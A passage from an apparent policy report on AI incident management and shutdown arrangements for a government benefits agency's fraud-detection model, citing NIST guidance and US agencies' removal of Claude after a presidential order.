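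American guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, introduces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers cyberattacks on AI as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work. The report records what participants think is missing but does not supply a procedure. Until NIST publishes one, a contract should name the person on each side who takes charge of an incident.

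### Shutdown and replacement

It should be easier to stop the fraud model than to restart it. The model finds about 17 frauds a week, and officers can still check those claims after a week's pause. If the faulty version kept running, it would put about 112 more honest households under investigation every week. The duty manager, the head of the fraud team and the security officer should therefore each be able to stop it alone, without fear of punishment for a false alarm. Only the senior official should be able to restart it, after hearing from someone outside the project. Regulators and courts may also order a shutdown. The supplier should be able to cut off service only in an emergency that the contract defines.

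Officers would then return to the plain earnings rule and read the original documents without summaries. This works only if the agency has kept enough staff who know how. American agencies had to give up Claude suddenly after the president's order. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access within days. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

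The benefits agency should find out earlier where it depends on AI by running without it for one week a year. It could then compare the queue, the errors and the frauds found with those of an ordinary week. When it retires the model, it should keep a sealed copy that can no longer score new claims, because a tenant may still appeal against a decision from the model's last month of use.
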